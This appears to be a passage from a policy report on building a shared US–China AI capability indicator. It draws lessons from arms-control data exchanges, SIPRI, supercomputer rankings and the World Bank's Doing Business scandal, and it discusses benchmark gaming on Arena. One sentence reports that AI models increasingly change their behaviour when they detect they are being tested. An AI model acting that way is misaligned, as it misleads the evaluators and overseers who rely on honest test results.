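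The OECD's main weakness is that the United States is a member and China is not, so China would have to accept measures and methods that its rival had helped to choose. An even smaller group, the G7, commissioned the company reports, and in its code it tells developers not to undermine "democratic values". China supported the UN panel, where it has a vote, and would probably prefer a UN body for the same reason.

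The wider partnership is growing but does not include China. GPAI (2026) welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia in February, bringing it to 46 members, and wants to expand further on the basis of "shared values". Saudi Arabia's admission shows that a country does not have to be a democracy to join. It is unclear whether the existing members would admit China, and Beijing may not want to join a group that has already settled its principles.

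China has taken part in PISA, the OECD's international tests of 15-year-old pupils, without being a member of the organisation. Shanghai came top in 2009 and 2012, and Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang came top as a group in 2018. Critics objected that these are among the richest parts of China and do not represent the country. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* describes a long-term aim of building "a PISA for AI", which could have the same problem if each government chose which models to submit.

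## What arms data exchanges and registers achieved

The OECD's reporting scheme excludes China, but rival governments have exchanged figures on their weapons for decades. Some of these exchanges gave officials very accurate counts of the other side's forces. They also tended to collapse when relations worsened, usually over disputes that had little to do with the figures. Outside institutes can keep publishing estimates then, because no government can end that work by withdrawing.

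### How New START worked

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia took effect in February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 missile launchers and bombers in all, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

The two governments had to agree on a unit before they could exchange data. For missiles they counted re-entry vehicles, the shells that each protect one warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. Neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so inspectors would have found none to count. The negotiators therefore counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20. The rule was arbitrary, but it was clear and applied to both countries.

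The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes most of the ways in which each government could check the other's warhead count:

1. Twice a year, each government declared its total and the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base.
2. Between declarations, each notified the other when a missile or launcher moved or changed status. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, and Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk.
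3. Inspectors could make 18 short-notice visits a year, ten of them to bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many re-entry vehicles each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted. The hosts could cover the re-entry vehicles, so inspectors learned how many there were but not what they looked like.
4. Satellites and other intelligence provided a check that needed no cooperation.

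Inspecting even ten missiles a year made large-scale cheating risky. If one in ten of a country's missiles carried more warheads than declared, inspectors who picked ten at random over a year would have a 65% chance of catching at least one. If one in four did, the chance would be 94%. If only one in 100 did, the chance would be about 10%, but cheating on that scale would hardly affect the military balance.

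The United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 21,727 notifications under New START by early 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*. The pandemic halted inspections in spring 2020, and from 2022 Russia refused to let them resume.

The public saw much less than the governments did. The first exchange produced just six published numbers, three for each country. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting* lists them, and the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START* gives Russia's figures for 2022:

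| | Limit from 2018 | United States, February 2011 | Russia, February 2011 | Russia, March 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,537 | 1,474 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 882 | 521 | 526 |
| All launchers and bombers | 800 | 1,124 | 865 | 761 |

In *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*, Kristensen pointed out that the governments had published far more under the earlier START treaty. When Russia's warhead count rose above 1,550 within New START's first year, outsiders could not tell why. Kristensen concluded in *New START Data* that the treaty was already increasing uncertainty about both countries' nuclear forces. This kind of exchange can correct what officials believe while doing little to inform voters, legislators or other governments.

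### Russia's suspension and the treaty's expiry

In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that his conditions for returning were that the United States end its support for Ukraine and that Britain and France join future arms talks. Neither condition concerned the accuracy of the data. Russia stopped sending data and notifications on 28 February. The United States then withheld its data update and, from June, its notifications. The U.S. State Department (2023) called these countermeasures reversible, but Russia did not resume its side of the exchange.

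The United States had less precise information but kept a good general picture. In its report on 2024, the State Department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits, but it could not say whether Russia had complied. It thought Russia had probably been close to the 1,550-warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. That uncertainty is far smaller than the error during the missile gap, when American forecasts were several times too high.

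Much of the difference is due to satellites. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the finding about a possible small breach came from national intelligence, not inspections. The exchange had mainly added detail that satellites could not supply, such as the number of warheads inside a missile's nose cone. The State Department also conceded that restoring the data and inspections would not have removed all its uncertainty.

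Almost three years after the suspension ended their data exchanges, both governments were still signalling that they kept to the treaty's central limits, according to Chatham House's *The US and Russia’s nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026). They could have expanded their deployed forces in that time. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load bombers within days or weeks and add several hundred warheads to submarines over many months. This is fairly good evidence that countries can keep to limits for a few years without exchanging data, at least when satellites would reveal a large build-up. However, the Federation expects both countries to plan increasingly for the worst case now that neither gets regular data on the other's forces.

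New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe its limits informally for another year, but Washington never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The Trump administration wants a new arrangement that also covers China. Beijing refuses to join disarmament talks at this stage and argues that the two countries with the largest arsenals should cut first.

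The presidents of all three countries met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. No negotiations had followed by the time the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) went to press. China's position on nuclear weapons suggests it might also resist an AI exchange if it thought the figures would lead to limits that kept it behind the United States.

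### Conventional forces in Europe

Two European arrangements broke down in a similar way, but more slowly. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, set equal ceilings for NATO and the Warsaw Pact on tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, attack helicopters and combat aircraft. Russia stopped implementing it in December 2007. The United States kept sharing data with Russia for almost four more years, according to commonspace.eu's *The United States has curbed its cooperation with Russia*. Russia completed its withdrawal in 2023, and NATO's members announced they would suspend the treaty in response, according to Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia’s withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023).

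The Vienna Document provides for an annual exchange of military information among the 57 members of the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). In January 2023 Russia told the other members that it would not take part that year. It cited Ukraine's refusal to participate and the Czech Republic's decision to stop applying the document to Russia, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kremlin refuses to disclose military data to OSCE members* (2023). Russia was still not participating in June 2025, when it defended its position in a statement available from the OSCE (2025).

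This exchange unsurprisingly failed during a war, when a government has reason to hide where its forces are. But an exchange that works only in calm periods can do little about misperception in a crisis, when a false belief is most dangerous.

### The UN Register and Taiwan

The UN Register of Conventional Arms relies on voluntary declarations and sets no limits, which makes it a closer precedent for a shared AI indicator than New START. Since 1992, the UN has called on governments to report their arms imports and exports each year. The register's seven categories are tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles with their launchers. Governments may also report the weapons they hold and those they buy from domestic manufacturers.

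Governments send in the previous year's figures by the end of May, and the UN Secretary-General publishes them in an annual report that autumn. Each year's register then stays open for late reports and corrections, according to the Acronym Institute. The UN has no inspectors to verify the figures. The main check is that the exporter and the importer should both report each delivery, so outsiders can look for mismatches.

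The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Retains Top Spot in Latest UN Conventional Arms Register* reports that between 93 and 97 countries took part in the Register in each of its early years. That was about half the UN's members, but it included most of the exporters, so the figures gave a rough picture of the world market. Many of the countries that stayed out disliked the Register's choice of categories. According to the Association, Arab states objected that it left out weapons of mass destruction, and African states objected that it left out small arms.

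China took part in the Register at first but withdrew in November 1998. *China pulls out of Arms Register over Taiwan* (Deen, 1998) reports that China vowed not to return unless the United States left Taiwan off its list of arms buyers. China regards Taiwan as one of its provinces and saw a separate entry as a sign of recognition as a state. The United States kept listing Taiwan after China withdrew, reporting 355 weapons exported there for 1998.

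China returned to the register in 2007. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that a country it did not name had stopped the "erroneous practice" and that this had resolved the problem. The dispute had kept one of the world's five major arms suppliers out for about nine years, and it ended when the United States changed what it reported, without anyone having to prove that a number was wrong.

An AI indicator could run into the same dispute over how to label Taiwan if it listed chip production by country. A table covering only the United States and China might avoid the dispute if it counted the chips each country has without listing where they came from.

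The United States has also left the Register. A presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026 ordered American agencies to stop taking part, to the extent the law permits. The memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), also covers the IPCC. The United States was the largest exporter in the Register's early years, so its absence leaves a large gap in the data.

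Reporting had weakened before that. In 2022 UNIDIR's *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* examined the decline in public reporting and found that many governments lack the staff and procedures to collect the data. It also discussed the complaint that reporting is unfair because a country that imports its weapons has to reveal them in its standard report, while one that makes its own can leave them out. An AI register that covered chip imports but not domestic production would treat countries just as unevenly.

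### How an outside institute became a common reference

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) tracks the arms trade without requiring governments to agree on anything. Its database goes back to 1950, and researchers and journalists use it widely.

Governments' own figures are a poor basis for comparison. SIPRI explains that governments have no agreed international definition of arms, use different lists, and have no standard way of collecting the financial data. Prices can also mislead, because one country may sell a weapon at full price while another gives the same weapon away.

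SIPRI therefore invented its own unit, the trend-indicator value (TIV), which measures the military resources transferred rather than the money paid for them. SIPRI bases the TIV on a core set of weapons with known production costs and values other weapons by comparing them with that set. The value of a delivery is the number of weapons multiplied by the value of each.

Suppose a new fighter has a TIV of 50 million. Country A buys ten for $1.2 billion, and country B receives ten free as military aid. Trade statistics would show $1.2 billion for A and nothing for B, but the TIV is 500 million for both. If A receives four aircraft this year and six next year, the database shows 200 million and then 300 million, because SIPRI counts deliveries, not orders. TIVs are useful for comparing arms flows, but a reader cannot convert them into dollars or divide them by a country's GDP.

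When several countries build a weapon together, SIPRI attributes the delivery to the country of final assembly. That rule is debatable, as is any rule for deciding whether Google DeepMind's models are British or American, but it is public and SIPRI applies it to every country. When new information appears, SIPRI updates the whole series back to the earliest year, so a change of method does not look like a sudden change in the arms trade. The missile gap estimators had no such safeguard when they changed their measure in 1960.

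SIPRI's database covers only arms transfers, so it leaves out weapons that a country makes for itself, which is a major omission. Researchers use the figures widely, but governments do not necessarily accept them. SIPRI's main advantage is that it can keep publishing when governments are in dispute. It estimated Chinese arms imports and exports even when China was absent from the UN Register.

Military spending is harder for outsiders to estimate, because much of it never crosses a border. In 2007 China put its defence budget at $45 billion, but some analysts thought the true figure could be several times higher if it included spending on new weapons (DefenceTalk). That September, Beijing announced that it would report its military spending to the UN every year (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokeswoman Jiang Yu's Remarks on China's Participation*, 2007). Regular reporting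 does not settle what the figure should include, and governments that declared their "AI investment" without first agreeing on a definition would have the same dispute.

### The transparency-security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why governments arm when an agreement to stop would save both sides money. A government could ease fears of secret cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere, but Coe and Vaynman argue that governments refuse because the inspectors would also learn things that would help the other side in a war.

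In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other monitors it. If future payoffs count almost as much as present ones, the first state will keep to an agreement when:

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and *τ* is the chance that the monitor detects an unsuccessful round. *S* is what the two states save by avoiding conflict or an arms race, which is the most the monitor can offer as a reward for compliance. *G* is what the cheater gains from having the new weapon instead of being caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheater expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

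With invented values of 10 for *S* and 1 for *k*, the formula gives the chance of detection that an agreement needs:

| Situation | Gain from cheating (*G*) | Chance of success per round (*λ*) | Detection chance needed (*τ*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40 | 20% | 63% |
| Less valuable weapon | 20 | 20% | 13% |
| Faster arming | 40 | 25% | 87% |

This minimum is the transparency requirement. If satellites and spies can meet it, the two states can make an agreement without inspections. Otherwise the first state has to allow inspections, but it can safely reveal only so much. If the monitor learned too much, it would rather exploit the information than honour the agreement. Suppose that in the starting case this happens once monitoring can detect 50% of attempts. The agreement needs at least 63%, so no level of inspection works, even though both states would be better off with a deal.

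New START stayed within these bounds by keeping the question narrow. Covered re-entry vehicles revealed the number of warheads and little else.

### Evidence from past negotiations

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on negotiations that differ in period, weapon and country. In each case they use historical records to judge how well the states could monitor without help and how dangerous policymakers thought inspections would be.

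| Negotiation | Was unilateral monitoring enough? | Perceived risk of inspections | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, between the world wars | Yes | Inspections not needed | Treaties without inspections |
| Air and land forces, between the world wars | No | Severe | No agreement |
| Nuclear freeze, 1964 | No | – | No agreement |
| SALT I | Yes, by satellite | Inspections not needed | Agreement |
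| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | No | Severe | No agreement |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1985–87 | No | Mild | Treaty with inspections |
| Iraq's weapons programmes, 1990–2003 | No | Severe | No agreement, then war |

The missile talks of the 1980s are the most useful of these cases because the weapon stayed the same while the inspections changed. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. In the second round it proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type without revealing the design of the others. The Soviet leadership also decided that its generals had been hiding waste and incompetence more than military secrets. Coe and Vaynman read this as a new judgement about security risks, but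 Soviet leaders may have wanted a treaty for other reasons and therefore judged the risks to be smaller.

Iraq's secrecy misled the United States, with disastrous results. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office that concealed the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as proof that Iraq had weapons to hide. More transparency could have corrected that belief, but it would also have exposed Saddam to the people trying to remove him.

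A state can have as much reason to hide military weakness as to hide strength. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen. France might then have stopped believing that Britain could protect it from Germany.

These cases are good evidence on when governments accept monitoring but weaker evidence on whether monitoring slows an arms race, and none shows that published figures alone reduce arming. The naval treaties reduced spending on large warships for more than a decade, but other kinds of arming continued. Those treaties and New START also imposed limits, so the effect of the information cannot be separated from the effect of the limits. Governments reported figures to the UN Register without accepting limits, but a government that bought fewer tanks after 1992 may have done so because the Cold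 War had ended.

### Applying the trade-off to AI

A test score can reveal almost as little sensitive detail as a count of covered re-entry vehicles. An evaluator can report that a model completed 20 of ExploitBench's 41 tasks without publishing any of the attacks. But someone has to run the test, and a rival that could query an unreleased model freely might copy some of its abilities through distillation. A fixed set of a few hundred questions would reveal much less, especially if a third party saw the answers and reported only the score.

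Compute figures are more revealing. If China declared exactly how many advanced chips it had, the United States would learn whether its export controls were working and where to tighten them, which would put China in much the same position as Britain with its empty stores.

Openness also works differently than it did in the Cold War. American officials then thought their open society put them at a disadvantage against a closed one, so they favoured inspections, which the Soviet Union resisted. With AI models the positions are partly reversed, because most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Mutual testing would therefore give China more new information than it would give the United States, so the United States has the stronger reason to refuse. China is probably still more secretive about chips and data centres.

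An indicator that came with no limits on AI would not have to meet the transparency requirement in Coe and Vaynman's model, because no government would have promised to stop anything. That makes it easier to set up than a treaty, but it also removes most of the reward for taking part, since a government would give up secrets in return for figures rather than its rival's restraint.

### What carries over and what does not

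The most useful precedent may be agreeing on the unit of measurement before exchanging data. New START's counting rule for bombers was plainly unrealistic, but it worked because both governments applied it for 12 years without reopening the question. Governments exchanging data on AI could likewise agree on a number format for counting compute, or a list of tests, and accept that the choice is imperfect.

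New START also limited non-deployed launchers, to stop either country from keeping spares that it could quickly bring into service. The AI equivalents are unreleased models and idle or newly built data centres, which a table of public test scores would miss.

A neutral compiler is harder to find. The UN could collect figures for the arms register, but the United States has now left it. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party could see sensitive information and report only whether a state was complying. They add that both governments would have to trust it to resist pressure and infiltration. The CIA's use of the Iraq inspections gives China a reason to doubt that it would. An institute that works from public information, as SIPRI does, holds no secrets to steal.

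The biggest difference between AI models and missiles is that models are easy to copy. A missile is in one place and has an identifier on its side that inspectors can read, but nobody can count the copies of an open-weight model. A count of models by country would therefore be a weaker guide to who could use them than a count of missiles is.

Civilian and military uses are also hard to separate. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma of governments that want to limit costly military competition without losing valuable civilian uses. In the 1920s the great powers could not agree on limits for military aircraft, partly because civilian factories could switch to making them. A company can put an AI model to a new use without a factory, and skill at finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders.

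The American and Russian governments could declare their missiles because they owned them. American frontier AI systems belong to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, so the US government would need their cooperation or a law compelling them to report. On the other hand, Coe and Vaynman expect inspections of civilian sites to be less dangerous than inspections of military bases, because civilian sites hold fewer state secrets. That advantage may be smaller for AI companies, whose training methods are commercially valuable and increasingly important to national security.

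The pace of change is a more practical problem. Russia declared 1,537 deployed warheads in February 2011 and 1,474 in March 2022, a difference of 4% in 11 years, so an update every six months was easily often enough. The gap between American and Chinese models can change much faster, so AI scores exchanged twice a year would often be out of date before the next exchange. New START's notifications would be a better example to follow, with each government reporting a major new model or data centre as it appears.

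## How countries and companies could distort or withhold the figures

A figure for national AI capability would be much easier to distort than the warhead counts under New START, which inspectors could check in person at the missile. The AI figure would depend on tests that developers can prepare for and on models that companies choose to release.

Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A benchmark score is informative while developers are mainly trying to build better models. Once they are trying to raise the score itself, they have a reason to use any method that raises it, even if the model becomes no more capable.

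A high score already brings a company customers and headlines. Distortion would become a bigger problem if governments used the scores to set export controls or to decide how fast their companies could develop AI, because governments would then care about the scores too. Unlike companies, they can forbid publication or threaten the funding of whoever compiles the scores. They might also want a lower score, which companies rarely do.

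A developer could raise its score without improving its model. A company or government could choose which models and results to reveal. A government could also pressure whoever compiles the figures.

### Raising the score without the capability

The best-documented case of gaming comes from Arena, the voting site Stanford HAI relied on when it claimed that the US–China gap had closed. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million Arena comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Between January and March 2025 they traced 27 private versions to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, ten to Google, and none to academic laboratories.

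Publishing only the highest of many scores raises a model's result because each score is partly luck, depending on which voters happen to see the model and what they ask. The highest score is likely to be a lucky one. Singh and colleagues showed the effect of luck by entering two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them.

The margins of error on those scores were about 21 points either way. If they are the usual 95% margins, simple statistics give the amount by which luck alone should lift the best of several identical copies above their true score:

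| Identical copies tested | Expected gain from publishing only the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 17 points |
| 27 | 22 points |

Real versions differ from one another, so the gain from entering several is probably larger. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a bigger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. That 38-point difference nearly matches the 39-point gap between the best American and Chinese models on Arena in March 2026. This evidence is thin because it comes from two pairs of models, and the margins of error on the second pair overlap. The paper also reports its simulations inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, which makes them harder to use.

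Private testing also gives a company more of the questions that Arena's users ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in training from zero to 70%, their models' win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The models improved little on other tasks, consistent with Goodhart's law.

Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, a Canadian developer that has entered its own models in Arena and competes with the companies the paper criticises. But Arena confirmed part of the problem in an April 2025 statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), in which it said Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Singh and colleagues name Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon as the main beneficiaries of private testing. All four are American, so a Chinese official could reasonably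 suspect that Arena had overstated American capability.

Arena's operators rejected much of the criticism. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, published when the site was called LMArena, argued that the bias from picking the best score disappears quickly as new votes arrive. New votes do correct for lucky scores, but they do not remove the advantage of a version chosen because it suits voters' tastes. The operators saw this as a benefit, telling users that helping models match millions of people's preferences was "a positive thing", according to The Decoder. That may well be true for someone choosing a chatbot, but matching voters' preferences distorts the scores for a government trying to judge a rival's capability.

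Arena's rules are now stricter. Its policy, last updated on 30 April 2026, requires developers to confirm in writing that the version they test is the one they will release. Arena removes a model if the public version differs, or if the developer does not release it within two weeks of the score. These rules deal with the Llama 4 problem, but companies can still test many versions and release the favourite. Arena still says that developers test differing numbers of variants under codenames. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to set a public limit on variants, such as three at a time, and to publish every score permanently.

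A model can also distort its score by behaving differently when it detects that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common.

### Looking stronger or weaker

A government might exaggerate its AI capability to deter a rival, attract investment or gain prestige. It might understate that capability to avoid provoking tighter export controls or a rival's crash programme. It may want to do both at once. A Chinese developer needs investors to see how good its models are, while officials in Beijing may prefer Washington to think that export controls are working.

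Releasing a model's weights is one of the most credible signals of capability, because a developer can't fake it. Khrushchev could announce missiles that did not exist, but anyone with enough chips could check Moonshot's claims about Kimi K3 once it had published the weights. Published weights show that a developer can do at least this well, but not what it has kept back. If the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, foreign analysts would struggle to tell whether those developers had fallen behind or were hiding their best work.

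Unreleased models are the largest omission from any public indicator. Suppose an American company keeps its best model private for three months. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, it hides 3.5 points of progress, two-thirds of the 5.2-point gap between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. If the company's internal progress is twice as fast, it hides seven points, more than the whole gap.

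Outsiders have seen some of these models, but only with the companies' permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a risk study for which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. No Chinese developer is on that list. Access can change from one model to the next. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to UK AISI for testing.

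### The redacted evidence at Anthropic

Much can stay hidden even when a developer cooperates, as METR's most detailed look inside one shows. METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores and training compute, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times as fast.

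Leaving out unreleased models can make it harder to tell whether progress has sped up or only jumped once. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding the internal models makes that argument much harder to defend. It also raises the estimated speed-up in benchmark scores from about 1.7 times to 1.9, a small change compared with METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

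METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication, and METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic's reason was that the material "could accelerate other AI developers", which is plausible because the study was about what makes a leading company's research go faster. But readers can't judge whether each cut was necessary, and METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

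Anthropic's general approach, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is to give outside evaluators deep access and let them publish reasoned conclusions, because some of the underlying information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The update gives compute and training details as examples of commercially sensitive information, and a national compute indicator would need those details.

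The access did let METR form its own view. METR also read a private version of Anthropic's risk report for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In the review, it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

A British parliamentary committee has so far failed to get the unredacted report from Anthropic. Its chair, Liam Byrne, asked for it on 27 November 2026. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, accepting that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and calling this a trade-off (White, 2026). Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026).

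Chinese officials can now read that an American evaluator thinks a leading American company has doubled its pace, but they have even less chance of seeing the evidence and no way to check the claim. Publishing an alarming conclusion without its evidence may increase the pressure to race more than either silence or full disclosure would.

### China's missing supercomputers

The TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers shows what happens when a country withholds its best results for years. Published twice a year since 1993, it ranks machines by the speeds their owners submit after running a standard calculation called Linpack. China first took the top place in 2010. Jack Dongarra, one of the list's founders, recalled that countries treated a place in the top ten as a "trophy", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country*.

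China then stopped submitting its leading machines. insideHPC (2025) dates this to 2017, Tom's Hardware to around 2021, and The Express Tribune (2026) to 2023. The dates may differ partly because China withdrew gradually. In 2022 it still had more machines on the list than any other country, though its newest ones were missing.

The explanations agree better than the dates do:

- A Chinese scientist told the South China Morning Post that research institutions had stopped submitting data because relations with the United States had worsened.
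- Chinese researchers told Dongarra that they were not permitted to submit, and he thought the aim was to avoid American attention. Tom's Hardware notes that Washington had by then put export restrictions on Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, and on the centre in Wuxi that runs the Sunway machines.
- Dongarra also told the Wall Street Journal that Beijing feared tougher American action if it boasted about its machines, as Asia Financial reports.

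None of these is an official Chinese explanation. If they are right, China gave up considerable prestige for secrecy. The Next Platform argued that publishing the results would have made China the first country to reach exascale (a billion billion calculations a second), a goal on which the United States had spent billions of dollars.

In 2022 the American machine Frontier was the only exascale computer on the Top500 list, although scientific papers had described two Chinese ones, OceanLight and Tianhe-3. Anyone relying on the list would have concluded that only the United States had built one. In *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*, Chik reports Dongarra's warning that the missing machines also falsify the historical record. insideHPC found no exascale systems on China's own list of its top 100 machines either.

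In June 2026, TOP500 announced in *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) that LineShine, a Chinese machine new to the list, had reached 2.198 exaflops and displaced the American El Capitan from first place. According to Fortune (2026), it became one of only five publicly verified exascale computers.

This time the ranking probably made China look stronger in AI than it is. LineShine has no graphics processors, the chips that developers normally use to train AI models. It came only fourth on a related test, HPL-MxP, and Tom's Hardware concluded that it is not a world-leading machine for AI training. American cloud companies also don't submit their largest systems to the ranking. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, told The Express Tribune that LineShine would not make the top five if they did.

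Experts quoted in the same article thought China had returned because it wanted recognition for its chip design. If so, it stayed away while a high rank might bring sanctions and came back when it had an achievement to advertise. Countries could make the same choice with a voluntary AI indicator, and readers could not tell from the table alone whether a country with a low score lacked capability or had withheld its best results.

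### Pressure on the compiler

A government that dislikes a figure can also complain to the people who produce it. The World Bank's annual Doing Business report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. After the Bank found irregularities in the data, it hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm's report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), is based on a review of 80,000 documents and interviews with more than three dozen current and former employees.

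China ranked 78th in the 2017 report, and the final draft of the 2018 report put it 85th. Senior Chinese officials had been telling the Bank's leaders for months that the ranking did not reflect their reforms. The Bank was negotiating an increase in its capital at the time and expected China to play a key role. In October 2017 its staff tried three ways to improve the result:

1. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked for a calculation that added Hong Kong's data to China's. This would have lifted China to 70th, but the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled it out for political reasons.
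2. Staff considered using the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results instead of the usual weighted average. They dropped the idea because the change would also have raised the ranks of similar countries.
3. A small group searched for individual entries that were open to question and changed three of them, on starting a business, credit law and taxes. China's score rose by almost a point and it returned to 78th.

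A senior official told the investigators that Georgieva thanked him for doing his "bit for multilateralism". In a statement to Devex, Georgieva rejected the findings about her role. Machen and colleagues found no proof that Kim directly ordered the changes. They also stressed that they were not accusing Chinese officials of anything improper, since governments often take a legitimate interest in their rankings. The Bank's leaders already had a strong reason to keep China happy, so China did not need to make an improper demand.

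Two years later the Bank changed Saudi Arabia's data. In a draft, Jordan ranked first for improvement and Saudi Arabia second. Simeon Djankov, a director at the Bank, sent an employee to check Jordan's figures. When they proved correct, the team raised Saudi Arabia's score enough to put it ahead of Jordan. Staff who objected feared for their jobs. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on subjects that the ranking measured, so the Bank had an interest in showing that the advice had worked.

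The World Bank (2021) released the investigation on 16 September 2021 and scrapped the rankings.

The compilers of an AI indicator would face similar temptations. The Bank's team could defend each of its changes to China's data individually, since experts did disagree about points such as the Chinese credit law. An AI index involves just as many judgements, such as which benchmarks to include or whether to use a developer's preferred prompt. Even small ones can matter, such as the one-point tolerance in Epoch AI's estimate of the gap. A compiler can also change a country's result by changing which territories it counts as part of that country, as the Hong Kong proposal shows, and China has already left one UN register over the labelling of Taiwan.

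### Remedies and their costs

Held-out tests work less well when a company runs its own model, because the tester has to send the questions to that company's servers. Singh and colleagues note that developers who serve their own models on Arena can collect every prompt users send. A tester can keep the questions secret by running an open-weight model on private machines. If the Chinese models are open-weight and the American ones are not, only the American companies could collect the questions, and Beijing would have good grounds to object. Both governments would also have to trust whoever keeps the test.

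Using new questions in each round limits the damage from leaks. The compiler could publish the old ones afterwards, which would let outsiders check the scoring. But good questions are expensive to write, and a new set may be harder for one country's models than for the other's. The compiler would also have to repeat some questions to keep editions comparable, and those are the most likely to leak.

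Several independent compilers would be harder to pressure than one. If the World Bank had had rivals measuring the same thing, China's sudden recovery would have looked odd. But more compilers would produce more disagreement, like that which already exists over the US–China gap. They would also offer less protection than they seem to if they relied on the same source, as the Safety Report and the UN panel both rely on Epoch AI.

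Published methods make tampering easier to spot. Djankov brought forward a change of method that lowered Azerbaijan's score. Staff told the investigators that this broke World Bank policy, but nobody could produce a written rule against it. Machen and colleagues recommended written procedures, outside audits and giving researchers the underlying data. However, developers can learn from written rules exactly what to optimise, and the underlying data may contain commercial secrets.

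Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. A shared indicator has the same problem, because neither side will accept it on an evaluator's word. But Anthropic might not have given METR access without a right to redact. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but still thought the report was worth having with them. A compiler that insisted on full publication could end up with less information.

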